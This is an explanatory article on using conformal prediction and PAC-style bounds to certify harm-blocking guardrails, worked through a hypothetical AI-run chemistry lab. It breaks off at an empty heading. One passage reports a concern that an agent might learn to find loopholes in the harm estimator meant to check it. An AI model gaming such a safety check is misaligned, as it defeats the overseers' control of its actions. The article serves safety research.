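# Conformal prediction and PAC-style guarantees for learned world models

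## What would it take to certify that an action is unlikely to cause harm?

Conformal prediction is a statistical technique for attaching error bounds to a model's predictions. Its user compares a finished model's predictions with the true outcomes on cases held back from training, and works out from the errors how far off the next prediction is likely to be. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) sets out the mathematics, which places no condition on the model and only a weak one on the data. Related methods give PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantees that an error rate stays below a chosen level, with a specified degree of confidence.

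These methods appeal to AI safety researchers because they can be used without understanding the inside of a neural network. Researchers want to turn a network's own estimate of how likely an action is to cause harm into a bound strong enough to support a safety argument, but it is less clear whether these methods can do that.

### A laboratory run by an AI

In a self-driving chemistry laboratory, an AI system designs experiments, runs them with robots, analyses the results and plans the next experiment. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposal for making such laboratories safe, points out that ordinary laboratory safety relies on a person being present. A trained chemist recognises when a reaction has begun to heat itself out of control, and acts. A language model can write a protocol that is correct in form but would still overheat the flask. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a single wrong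 command about the order of reagents or the temperature could cause a spill, fire or explosion. *LABSHIELD* (2026), a benchmark of laboratory safety, found that current models still have significant trouble interpreting complex laboratory risks.

Suppose an AI agent runs a chemistry laboratory and proposes one step at a time, such as adding five millilitres of a reagent to a flask at 60 °C. A learned predictor gives each step a harm score between 0 and 1. A guardrail, a check that blocks an action when its estimated or bounded harm probability is too high, compares the score with a threshold and either passes the step to the robots or blocks it. The laboratory logs the outcome of each step the robots carry out. The owners define harm in advance as the vessel bursting or venting gas into the room, so each outcome is a plain yes or no. Blocked steps produce no outcome, so the owners also run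 a trial period in which the robots carry out every proposed step behind a blast shield.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed this kind of guardrail for AI agents in general. Its predictor, Scientist AI, has no goals and estimates the probability that another system's proposed action will do harm. A warning follows when that probability crosses a threshold. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the same check for an agent that proposes a software patch. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a laboratory design in which the agent chooses measurements within limits that people have approved, while separate laboratory software has the authority to run the instruments.

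Some hazards can be controlled without a learned predictor. *Safe-SDL* recommends fixed limits on temperature and pressure, and a controller that replaces a dangerous command with the nearest one that keeps the equipment inside its safe region. Engineers can prove that such a controller works if they have equations for how the vessel heats and cools. An AI that explores new reactions will reach mixtures for which nobody has those equations, and for those mixtures the guardrail depends on a score learned from data.

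### Where the harm score comes from

Behind the score stands a world model: a model that predicts what will happen next, given the situation and an action. In the laboratory the situation is the contents and temperature of the flask, and the action is the proposed step. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, write the harm probability as a sum over the states s′ in which action a could leave a system now in state s:

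P(harm | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × P(harm | s′)

The probability of a harmful outcome is the sum, over every state the flask might end up in, of the chance of reaching that state times the chance that the state counts as harmful.

Usually more than one world model fits the data. A Bayesian keeps them all, gives each a prior weight, and raises or lowers that weight according to how well the model predicted the observations. The updated weights form the posterior. Suppose that under one model, with posterior weight 0.9, the reagent is pure and the probability of harm is 1%. Under another, with weight 0.1, the reagent contains traces of a metal that speeds up the reaction, and the probability of harm is 31%. The Bayesian estimate of the probability of harm is the weighted average, 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.31, or 4%.

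That average is some way from 31%, the correct probability if the metal is there. Bengio and colleagues compare the situation to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. The correct member may be outvoted, but the highest harm probability that any member gives cannot underestimate the truth. Their harm bounds therefore use the highest probability given by any theory that remains plausible, and the proofs work by showing that the true theory keeps enough posterior weight to be included.

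Exact calculation over every theory of chemistry is infeasible, so a learned Bayesian predictor uses a trained neural network to approximate the probability a Bayesian would assign to a statement, given a prior and the data. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a current version of Scientist AI that takes this approach. It assigns probabilities to statements in ordinary language, and its guardrail withholds an output when the predicted odds of harm exceed the odds of harm from abstaining by more than a set margin. The comparison with abstaining would matter in the laboratory too, since leaving a flask alone when it is already warming may be dangerous.

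### The demand for a quantitative guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a research programme called guaranteed-safe AI, which it defines by three parts. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. For the laboratory, it might require the probability of a burst or a leak to stay below some figure. A verifier then produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee may be a formal proof, a bound on a probability, or an estimate that converges on such a bound as computation increases. The world model must also cover every future effect relevant to the specification, erring on the side of caution where possible.

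Dalrymple and colleagues want this kind of certification because they think testing is not enough. People who probe a system for failures can miss serious ones, and even a long record without failures is evidence only about the conditions in which it was collected. For example, a self-driving car may cover a million miles without a driver stepping in, but that record no longer supports predictions about future miles if other motorists start to drive more aggressively around such cars. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10 and reserve the strongest grades for methods that at least quantify how much of the space of possible situations remains unchecked. A method that gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure gets a 9.

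A proof that a plan is safe relative to the world model applies to the real world only to the extent that the model is accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a simple case where the model is wrong with at most some fixed probability at each step. If that probability is one in a thousand and a 1,000-step plan is provably safe in the model, the proof supports a real-world safety probability of only 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%. A safety argument of this form needs a figure for how often the model errs, and that figure has to be small.

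As of April 2025, nobody had a convincing way to supply such figures for the largest AI systems. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), which came out of a meeting of more than a hundred researchers and officials in Singapore that month, lists quantitative verification among its research priorities and states that methods at the time could not give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems.

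### Why a stated probability is not enough

A predictor can give a step a harm score of 0.04 without any guarantee that the step has a 4% chance of causing harm, since a network could output 0.04 for every step. Three separate problems can make the score differ from the true risk.

Training may leave the network far from the posterior it should approximate. Bengio and colleagues (2024) list as an open problem how to correct conservatively for a learned predictor's errors, and they worry that an agent proposing actions might learn to find loopholes in the risk estimator. Dalrymple and colleagues make a related complaint about learned world models in general, which they say tend to be "confidently incorrect in novel situations".

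The posterior may itself be wrong. If the laboratory's records contain nothing about metal traces, even exact Bayesian inference from those records could underestimate the probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues, in the 2026 paper, state that their safety result holds relative to the posterior and leave open whether the data contain enough information to assess the hazards. Their theorem limits the chance that training produces a predictor that underestimates harm in a coordinated way across many queries. It does not cover errors that come simply from too little data or computation, which are the more ordinary worry with a flask of unfamiliar chemicals.

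Finally, the definition of the harm event may be wrong, for example because it omits slow leaks. Statistical checks on the predictor can't fix this, because the log would record steps with slow leaks as harmless.

A wrapper addresses the first two problems together. It is a procedure that adds an error guarantee to a finished predictor without changing the predictor. It uses a calibration set, which consists of held-out cases with known outcomes. In the laboratory, these would be steps from the trial period that were not used in training. The wrapper compares the harm scores of those steps with what happened and adjusts the guardrail's threshold until errors are rare enough, with an allowance for the limited number of cases. Because the comparison is with outcomes, it does not matter whether a low score came from poor training or a misleading posterior.

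Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds even when the model fits the data extremely badly. The prediction sets around a bad model's forecasts, however, become large and sometimes infinite. The equivalent in the laboratory is a guardrail that blocks nearly everything, which is safe by the agreed measure but of little use to a chemist.

### What the calibration cases must have in common with the next one

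The wrapper's guarantee requires the calibration cases to be a fair sample of future cases. The weakest usual form of this condition is exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration cases and the new case were equally likely to come in any order. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) explains how exchangeability lets performance measured on the calibration sample carry over to future cases.

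Suppose we randomly shuffle the logged steps from the trial period, then use the first 500 as the calibration set and the next one as the new case. These 501 steps are exchangeable because the shuffle made every order equally likely.

If the log is kept in date order, and the laboratory worked with dilute solutions in water until June and with peroxides, which can explode, from July, then calibrating on the spring entries and deploying in the autumn breaks exchangeability. Anyone who saw the entries shuffled could tell that they were out of order.

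Exchangeability is weaker than independence. Suppose the laboratory buys one drum of solvent for the whole trial, the drum has an even chance of being contaminated, and the steps are otherwise alike and unrelated. An accident on the first step then makes an accident on the second more likely, so the steps are dependent. But every ordering of a given set of outcomes is still equally probable, so the outcomes are exchangeable. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the general rule that any mixture of exchangeable distributions is exchangeable.

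### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose the shuffled cards are a fair model of the laboratory's future and the wrapper has set a threshold. Let α be the tolerated error rate, where an error means that the guardrail allows a step and the step causes harm. The claim that "the error rate is at most α" could mean any of three things.

A marginal guarantee says that harm is rare on average over cases:

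P(the next step is allowed and causes harm) ≤ α

Suppose that 990 of 1,000 proposed steps are routine weighing and mixing with no chance of harm. The other ten add water to a hot, reactive mixture, and each has a 50% chance of bursting the flask. A guardrail that allows all 1,000 steps has an average harm rate of 0.5%, which satisfies the guarantee at α = 1%, even though a chemist standing next to one of those ten flasks faces a 50% risk.

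A marginal guarantee also averages over calibration sets, as *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes. If one step in a hundred is dangerous, a calibration set of 200 independently drawn steps will contain no dangerous steps about 13% of the time, and the threshold will then be based on routine steps alone. The guarantee averages over these sets and all the others that could have been drawn, but the laboratory draws only one set and has to use the threshold it produces.

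A PAC guarantee deals with that. It says that harm is rare on average over cases, with a stated confidence in the calibration sample. Writing δ for the chance that the guarantee fails because of an unlucky sample:

P(the calibration set yields a guardrail with harm rate at most α) ≥ 1 − δ

With δ = 0.05, at most one in twenty laboratories following the procedure would end up with a guardrail whose true harm rate exceeds α. This guarantee requires a somewhat more cautious threshold and a stronger assumption than exchangeability. Angelopoulos and colleagues require independent sampling because exchangeability alone does not ensure that a calibration set resembles the population it came from. The harm rate is still an average over steps, so it can be low even though the ten flasks are dangerous.

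A conditional guarantee says that harm is unlikely for this particular action:

P(harm | s, a) ≤ α, for the state s and the action a at hand

*Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) illustrates the difference with a clinic. A patient may reasonably ask whether the stated error rate applies to people with her particular features, and she cannot learn this from an average over all patients.

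The kind of guarantee needed depends on who will use it. A regulator who sets a limit on accidents per year can work with an average, preferably one with a stated confidence. A guardrail must decide whether to allow or block a single step on a particular flask, so its operators would like a conditional guarantee, one that holds for that specific situation. But when situations vary continuously, as temperatures and concentrations do, no method can provide a useful conditional guarantee without further assumptions.

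## How does conformal prediction work?

Conformal prediction is the standard way to get a guarantee that holds on average over cases. It outputs a prediction set, a list or range of outcomes meant to contain the true one. The probability that the set contains the true outcome is its coverage, and the user chooses a target coverage, 1 − α, in advance. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered the method in the 1990s, and Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer brought the theory together in a 2005 book, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) stresses that the method does not try to solve the prediction problem from scratch.

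The original form, full conformal prediction, requires retraining the predictor for every candidate outcome. Most people now use split conformal prediction, which Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2002. It needs only one trained predictor, but some data must be set aside for calibration. Harm is a difficult first example, so the explanation starts with temperature.

### From a forecast to a prediction set

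Suppose the laboratory's predictor forecasts the highest temperature a flask will reach after each step. The owners have 999 logged steps that were not used in training, so n = 999, and they want 90% coverage, so α = 0.1.

1. Fix the predictor. Nobody retrains or adjusts it from here on.
2. Give each calibration case a nonconformity score, a number that is high when the outcome fits the prediction badly. Here the score is the size of the error: if the forecast was 64 °C and the flask reached 67 °C, the score is 3.
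3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean "round up". Here k = 1,000 × 0.9 = 900. Suppose the 900th smallest score is 6 °C.
4. For a new step, return every outcome whose score would be no higher than the threshold. If the forecast is 50 °C, the prediction set runs from 44 °C to 56 °C.

The first step matters because a predictor trained on the calibration cases would usually make smaller errors on them than on new ones. Subtler uses of the calibration data can also invalidate the guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of a user who has two finished predictors and keeps the one with the lower error on the calibration set. The 90% guarantee then no longer holds, even though neither predictor trained on those cases. Choosing between them on other data avoids this problem.

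### The proof

The proof requires the 999 calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable. The predictor is fixed, so each case's score depends only on that case, and the 1,000 scores are also exchangeable. If no two scores are equal, every ordering of them from smallest to largest is equally probable, so the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000.

The prediction set contains the true outcome exactly when the new score is no higher than the 900th smallest calibration score. In that case, at most 899 calibration scores are lower than the new one, so it ranks between 1st and 900th among all 1,000 scores. The probability of this is 900/1,000, or 90%.

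For any n and α for which k is no larger than n, the same count gives

coverage = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ / (n + 1)

Rounding up adds at most one position out of n + 1, so

1 − α ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The right-hand side limits over-coverage, the amount by which coverage exceeds the level the user asked for. With 999 calibration cases and no tied scores, the excess is at most 0.1 percentage points. Ties, which would be common if the thermometer recorded whole degrees, don't affect the lower limit. They can push coverage above the upper limit, but by at most the probability that the new score equals one of the calibration scores.

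The "+1" in the formula accounts for the new case, which is ranked along with the calibration cases. Without it, a user with ten calibration cases would take the ninth smallest score, and coverage would be 9/11, or 82%. The correct rule takes the tenth, and coverage is 10/11, or 91%. With only eight cases, k is nine, but there is no ninth score. By convention the threshold is then infinite, and the set contains every possible temperature. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025) point out in *Extreme Conformal Prediction* that this happens whenever α is below 1/(n + 1), which is a serious limitation for anyone concerned with very rare events.

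The argument doesn't depend on how the predictor works or how temperatures are distributed, so statisticians call the guarantee distribution-free.

### Coverage varies from one calibration set to the next

The 90% is an average over calibration sets, so the true coverage of the laboratory's single 6 °C threshold is unknown and may be, for example, 89% or 91%.

If the cases are independent draws from one distribution, this variation in coverage can be described exactly. Each score can be converted to the share of all possible steps that would score lower. When scores vary continuously, these shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores. A threshold's coverage is the share of steps that would score below it, so the laboratory's coverage behaves like the 900th smallest of 999 random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

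That quantity follows a Beta distribution, a type of distribution on the range from 0 to 1. The general form is Beta(k, n + 1 − k), which here is Beta(900, 100). Its mean is 0.9 and its variance is α(1 − α)/(n + 2), so its standard deviation is about 0.95 percentage points. Roughly one calibration set in fifty will produce a threshold whose true coverage is below 88%. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, suggest that about 1,000 calibration cases are enough for most purposes, since coverage then typically lies between 88% and 92%.

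Coverage varies more with smaller calibration sets. With 99 cases, average coverage is still 90%, but the standard deviation is three percentage points. A user who wants a coverage guarantee that holds with a stated confidence for their particular threshold can run the same procedure with a somewhat smaller α. The next section covers these PAC guarantees.

### A bad predictor keeps the guarantee

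Suppose a fault makes the predictor forecast 20 °C for every step. The rank argument still holds, so coverage is still 90%. But the errors are large, and the 900th smallest might be 70 °C. Every prediction set would then run from −50 °C to 90 °C, which would not help a chemist who needs to know whether a particular flask is about to boil.

Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a procedure that ignores the input and returns all possible outcomes 90% of the time and no outcomes the rest of the time. Its coverage is exactly 90%, so coverage alone is not evidence that a predictor is good. Judging a predictor also requires looking at the size of its sets and whether they are small for easy cases and large for hard ones.

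The choice of score affects whether the margin varies from step to step. When the score is the plain error, every forecast gets the same 6 °C margin, whether the robot is weighing salt or adding water to a hot, reactive mixture. If the predictor also estimates its own uncertainty, the user can divide each error by that estimate before ranking. With a threshold of 2 on this new scale, a weighing step with an estimated uncertainty of 0.5 °C gets a margin of 1 °C, and a reactive step with an estimated uncertainty of 8 °C gets 16 °C. Coverage is still guaranteed only on average, but the margin now reflects the estimated uncertainty of each step.

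For a learned Bayesian predictor, a natural score is the negative of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred, so surprising outcomes score high. For a continuous quantity such as temperature, probability density replaces probability. The prediction set contains every outcome to which the predictor gives a probability or density above some cut-off. The conformal user chooses this cut-off from the calibration data, whereas a Bayesian who trusted the posterior completely would choose it so that the set had 90% posterior probability.

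Angelopoulos and Bates report that, under certain technical assumptions, these sets have the smallest average size of any conformal procedure with the same coverage. If the prior is poor or the training incomplete, the sets will usually grow, but their coverage will not change. However, coverage is the wrong property to guarantee when the outcome is harm.

### Always answering "no harm"

In the guardrail example, the outcome of a step is either "harm" or "no harm". Suppose 0.5% of the steps that the agent proposes would cause harm if the robots carried them out. A predictor that always answers "no harm" is then correct on 99.5% of steps, so it meets a 90% or 99% coverage target but misses every harmful step.

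Running the full conformal procedure does not remove the problem. Let the score be one minus the probability the predictor gave to the outcome that occurred. About five of 999 calibration steps will be harmful, so the harmless steps largely determine the threshold. Suppose the 900th smallest score is 0.03. The prediction set then includes "harm" only when the predicted probability of harm is at least 0.97. A step with a predicted harm probability of 0.40 gets an empty set, since neither answer qualifies. A step with a predicted harm probability of 0.02 gets the set "no harm", and if it bursts the flask, that error falls within the permitted 10%, which is about twenty times the share of steps that are harmful.

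To be sure of missing at most 5% of harms by choosing a smaller α, the owners would need an overall error rate of 5% of 0.5%, or one in 4,000. They would need at least 3,999 calibration cases to get a finite threshold, and with exactly that number the threshold would be the largest calibration score. If the predictor had given one harmless calibration step a harm score of 0.99, the threshold would be at least 0.99. Any new step with a harm score between 0.01 and 0.99 would then get both answers, "harm" and "no harm".

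### Calibrating on the harmful cases alone

A better fix is label-conditional conformal prediction, which sets a separate threshold for each outcome. Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate it with a medical classifier that sorts patients into "normal" and "cancer". A hospital may want the prediction sets to contain the true label for 95% of patients with cancer and also for 95% of those without it. Because a new patient's true label is unknown, the procedure tries each label in turn and compares the patient with the calibration cases that had that label.

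The guardrail needs only the "harm" half of this. Suppose the trial period behind the blast shield produced 99 harmful steps, and the owners want at most 5% of harmful steps to get through, so α = 0.05. They find the fifth smallest of the 99 harm scores. If the lowest five are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.08, the guardrail allows a new step only if its harm score is below 0.08.

To see why this works, suppose that the next step is harmful and that its score is exchangeable with the other 99. If all 100 scores are sorted from smallest to largest, the new score is equally likely to be in any of the 100 positions. The guardrail lets the step through only if its score is below the fifth smallest of the other 99. At most four scores can then be below it, so it is in one of the first five positions, which has a probability of 5/100, or 5%. Ties can only lower this probability, because the guardrail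 blocks a step whose score equals the cut-off.

With m harmful cases, the cut-off is the ⌊α(m + 1)⌋-th smallest harmful score, where ⌊ ⌋ means "round down". This is split conformal prediction with the scale reversed, since a low harm score is a bad fit to the label "harm". The method is also a statistical test. For each new step, the guardrail counts the harmful cases with the same or a lower score, adds one, and divides by m + 1, here 100. The result is a p-value for the hypothesis that the step is harmful, and the guardrail allows the step when the p-value is 0.05 or less. A p-value of 0.05 means that no more than 5% of harmful steps look as safe as this one, not that this step has a 5% chance of doing harm.

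Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) built warning systems for robots in this way in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*. They prove a slightly looser bound than the one above, α + 1/(m + 1), which would be 6% in the laboratory. In one test, the system warned a driver when another vehicle was about to come too close. The forecasting model Trajectron++ predicted where other road users would go, and the system compared the predicted distance with those predicted in known dangerous situations. On real driving data with α = 0.05, the share of dangerous situations without a warning stayed below the theoretical limit. False alarms were rare, under 1% in many set-ups, and most experiments used only about 50 dangerous examples.

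### What the 5% refers to

The guarantee limits the share of harmful steps that the guardrail allows. It does not directly limit the share of allowed steps that are harmful, or the number of accidents a year, because those also depend on how often the agent proposes harmful steps. If 0.5% of proposed steps are harmful and the guardrail allows 5% of those, about one in every 4,000 proposals will cause a laboratory accident. If the agent starts proposing harmful steps ten times as often, the rate rises to one in 400, even though the 5% guarantee still holds.

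The guarantee also does not limit the number of harmless steps that the guardrail blocks. If the predictor gave scores near zero to five of the 99 harmful steps, the cut-off would also be near zero and the robots would do very little.

Having too few harmful examples has a similar effect. With α = 0.05 the laboratory needs at least 19 of them, because with 18 the cut-off rank rounds down to zero and the guardrail blocks every step. Luo and colleagues prove that any rule that relies only on the ranking of the scores must raise false alarms on at least a fraction 1 − (m + 1)α of safe cases.

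With nine harmful examples and α = 0.05, the guardrail must block at least half of all steps. If it used the smallest of the nine harmful scores as its cut-off, one harmful step in ten would get through on average. To bring that down to one in twenty, it would have to ignore the score half the time and block the step. Avoiding this takes at least 19 harmful examples for a 5% target, and Luo and colleagues suggest collecting about half as many again, or around 30.

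### Harmful examples that resemble future harms

All of this depends on having harmful examples. At a rate of 0.5%, collecting 99 of them takes about 19,800 trial steps and means bursting or venting 99 vessels behind the blast shield. A laboratory might accept that with small flasks, but not for a harm so severe that a single example would be a disaster.

The 99 harmful cases must also be exchangeable with future harmful steps. In one respect this requirement is weaker than the one in the temperature example. Because the proof doesn't involve harmless steps, the laboratory can change its routine work, and harm can become more or less frequent, without affecting the 5%. But the kinds of harmful step, and the scores they receive, must stay the same. If all 99 examples were reactions that overheated, and the laboratory then began working with gases under pressure, a leaking valve might get a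 harm score lower than any in the calibration set. Weighted versions of conformal prediction can correct for some such changes.

The examples also have to come from the trial period. Once the guardrail is running, the log contains only the harms it failed to stop, all with scores below the cut-off. Adding them to the calibration set would bias a fair sample toward low scores.

If the owners can foresee different kinds of harm, they can calibrate separately for each. Label-conditional calibration is a special case of Mondrian conformal prediction, in which the user groups examples by situation, outcome or both and computes a threshold for each group. The laboratory might have one group for harmful steps that involve peroxides and another for all other harmful steps. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds within every group if the user chooses the groups without looking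 at the calibration data. However, each group needs its own 19 harmful examples, which limits how many groups the owners can use.

Even with a fair sample, the true share of harmful steps that a guardrail lets through depends considerably on which 99 harmful examples are drawn. If the examples are independent, this share follows a Beta(5, 95) distribution, with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. About one laboratory in ten would end up with a guardrail that lets through more than 8% of harmful steps. Logging more harmless steps does not reduce this uncertainty, so a laboratory with 19,800 logged steps, 99 of them harmful, is as uncertain about its miss rate as one that logged only 99 harmful steps.

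Exchangeability between the calibration set and each new harmful step limits the chance of missing that step, but the misses can still be correlated. Luo and colleagues think this matters little to an individual driver, who is unlikely to have more than one collision, but more to a company with a large fleet. They found little correlation between failures in their driving data. A firm that ran the same guardrail in a hundred laboratories would have reason to check for correlation in its own data, because one contaminated batch of solvent delivered to all of them could produce the same misleadingly low harm score in each.

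## How do PAC-style methods bound a harm rate?

A regulator may care more about how often a harmful step gets past the guardrail and bursts a flask than about the share of harmful steps the guardrail catches. The harm rate R is the probability that the next proposed step is both allowed and harmful. PAC methods give an upper bound on R that holds with a stated confidence.

Suppose the agent has moved on to more reactive chemistry. The owners run a new trial of 2,000 steps, again carrying out every step behind the blast shield, and 40 steps cause harm. At its current threshold, the guardrail would have blocked 34 of the 40 harmful steps and let the other six through. The observed harm rate with the guardrail is therefore 6/2,000, or 0.30%. The true rate may be higher, since another 2,000 steps might have produced three such harms or ten.

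### A threshold fixed before the trial

If the owners chose the threshold before the trial, and the steps are independent draws from one distribution, the number of harms that get through follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 2,000 tosses of a biased coin. Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published an exact bound for this situation in 1934. With n steps and k harms let through, the upper limit is the value of R that solves

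Σ C(n, i) Rⁱ (1 − R)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, summing over i = 0, 1, …, k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i steps out of n. The left-hand side is the probability of seeing k or fewer harms when the true rate is R. With n = 2,000, k = 6 and δ = 0.05, the solution is about 0.59%. If the true rate were that high, six or fewer harms would turn up in only one trial in twenty, and if it were higher still, they would turn up less often.

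As with any PAC guarantee, the confidence applies to the procedure, so at most one laboratory in twenty would compute a limit below its own true rate. At 99% confidence, the limit rises only to about 0.73%.

Cruder formulas are common, and for rare harms they give much looser bounds. Hoeffding's inequality in its simplest form adds √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) to the observed rate, which here gives 3.0%, ten times the observed rate. This bound is loose because it uses only the range of the losses, so it allows for as much random variation as a fair coin would produce. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) describes a sharper bound, Hoeffding–Bentkus, which combines two inequalities and gives 0.68%. It recommends the exact binomial limit whenever the outcome is a plain yes or no. The other inequalities are for graded losses, such as the fraction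 of a flask's contents that escapes.

### Choosing the threshold on the same data

The owners would like to try many thresholds on the 2,000 steps and keep the one that blocks the fewest harmless steps while its limit on the harm rate stays below a target α.

An unsafe setting may look safe by luck. Each limit has a 5% chance of being too low, and searching for good results tends to pick out the settings where that happened. Angelopoulos and Bates show that if the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of N unsafe settings passes is 1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ. For N = 100 and δ = 0.05, that is 99.4%. Tests on one shared log are correlated, so the real figure is usually lower, but it can still be far above 5%.

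A single threshold on the harm score can be chosen from the data without weakening the guarantee. Let λ be the guardrail's strictness, so that it blocks every step with a harm score of 1 − λ or more, and λ = 1 blocks everything. Raising λ never lets through more harms, so the true harm rate never rises as λ increases. Bates and colleagues use this property in their method, risk-controlling prediction sets. The user picks the smallest λ for which the upper limit is below α at that setting and at every stricter one.

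To see why this works, let λ* be the setting where the true rate is exactly α. Every unsafe setting is less strict than λ*, so the procedure can reach one only if the limit at λ* was below α, and therefore too low. This happens with probability at most δ. The owners do not know λ*, but it is fixed, so only the limit at λ* has to hold, however many settings they try.

With α = 0.6% and δ = 0.05, the owners would choose the least strict setting that lets through at most six harms, because seven harms would give a limit of 0.66%. They have to choose α before looking at the data. The predictor can be trained on any data, since Bates and colleagues require only that the calibration cases and the future cases come from the same distribution.

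### Learn Then Test

The argument fails when the settings cannot be ordered from strict to lenient. Suppose the guardrail has two cut-offs, one on the harm score and one on the predictor's uncertainty, with ten possible values each. One combination may be stricter on the harm score and another stricter on uncertainty, so neither is sure to let through fewer harms.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each combination as a hypothesis to be tested:

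1. For each setting, assume that it is unsafe, meaning that its true harm rate exceeds α.
2. Compute a p-value, which is the probability of seeing so few harms if the rate were α. For six harms in 2,000 steps and α = 0.6%, the p-value is about 0.045.
3. Certify the settings whose p-values are small enough, using a correction that keeps the chance of certifying any unsafe setting below δ.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides δ by the number of settings. With 100 settings, each must pass at δ = 0.0005. A setting that lets through six harms then has an upper limit on its harm rate of about 0.95%, compared with 0.59% for a threshold fixed in advance.

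Fixed-sequence testing often needs less calibration data. The user orders the settings before seeing that data, usually starting with those most likely to be safe, then tests each at the full δ and stops at the first failure. If the first setting fails, none is certified. An unsafe setting can be certified only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. Any order fixed in advance is valid, but a poor one may stop the search early. The user can then pick any certified setting, even using the same calibration data, because the guarantee covers all of them at once.

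*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that helps clinicians check AI-written medical summaries. It flags a sentence in the source record when the sentence scores high enough on both importance and the likelihood that the summary left it out. Calibrating only the importance cut-off and adding the second condition afterwards would break the guarantee, because the second condition would hide some omissions that the calibration had counted as found. The same problem would arise if a laboratory calibrated a guardrail and then added a rule that allowed some of the steps it had blocked.

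Bedi and colleagues tested 441 pairs of cut-offs in a fixed order. They aimed to miss at most 15% of omissions on average per document, with 95% confidence. Over 100 random splits of each of five datasets, the average share missed was between 2.0% and 10.4%. Keeping misses this low would add to clinicians' reading time, since the tool flagged between 62% and 72% of all source sentences on the three datasets with the longest records. The guarantee also holds only relative to the omission labels, which came from the language model GPT-5. On one dataset, agreement between GPT-5's labels and clinicians' labels was 0.80, compared with 0.85 between two clinicians.

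### Conformal risk control

Conformal prediction has its own extension from prediction sets to rates. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) replaces the question of whether a set contains the truth with a loss Lᵢ(λ), which measures how badly case i goes at strictness λ. For the guardrail, the loss is 1 if it allows step i and the step causes harm, and 0 otherwise. Let B be the largest possible loss. The user picks the least strict λ for which

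(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

and the expected loss on the next case is then at most α.

The proof starts from an imaginary user who already knows the loss curve of the new case. This user picks the least strict λ at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α. The choice doesn't depend on the order of the cases, and exchangeability makes the new case equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss at that setting is at most α. The real user has to substitute the worst possible loss, B, for the new case's loss. The resulting setting is at least as strict, and a stricter setting can't raise the loss, so the bound still holds.

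Because the cases are exchangeable, the new case is typical of the rest. The last step needs a loss that never rises as λ increases. Some setting must also be strict enough to be safe, and for the guardrail that setting is blocking everything.

The bound B matters most when losses are very unequal. If the owners measured harm in money and the worst conceivable accident cost £10 million, the term B/(n + 1) alone would add about £5,000 per step, even if no step in the trial had cost anything. Counting each burst flask as 1 avoids this problem by ignoring how bad the accident was. Methods that control the tail of the loss distribution are an alternative, but they have their own problems when the worst losses are missing from the data.

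### Why the same guardrail gets two figures

For the laboratory, B = 1. If the guardrail lets through six harms, the left-hand side of the formula is 7/2,001, or about 0.35%. So a target of 0.35% under conformal risk control gives the same guardrail as a target of 0.6% with 95% confidence under the binomial method. In both cases the owners use the least strict setting that lets through at most six harms.

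Like coverage, the true harm rate varies from one calibration set to the next. If the steps are independent and the harm scores have a continuous distribution, the true rates of many laboratories using this rule follow a Beta(7, 1,994) distribution. Its mean is 7/2,001, or about 0.35%, which is the conformal figure, and its 95th percentile is 0.59%, which is the binomial figure. About 45% of the laboratories would have a true rate above 0.35%.

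A safety argument for one laboratory should therefore use 0.59%, and report it with the 95% confidence, the number of steps and how the owners set the threshold, because other laboratories' good luck can't make up for its own bad luck. Over 10,000 proposed steps, a rate of 0.35% means 35 accidents and 0.59% means 59. An insurer that covers a thousand separately calibrated laboratories could reasonably use 0.35% to estimate its total claims.

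If the argument rests on several such limits, their failure probabilities add up. Ten limits at 95% confidence could leave as much as a 50% chance that at least one is wrong. Giving each limit a δ of 0.005 brings the total back to 5%, and raises the limit for six harms from 0.59% to about 0.78%. Raising the confidence is easier than showing a lower harm rate, which requires either fewer harms let through or many more steps.

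One advantage of conformal risk control is that it needs only exchangeability. If all the steps share a drum of solvent that may be contaminated, they are exchangeable but not independent. The 0.35% then still holds as an average over clean and contaminated drums, but the binomial limit is no longer justified. Most owners would want to know about the drum they have, so running the trial across many drums is the better remedy.

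### Two language-model guardrails

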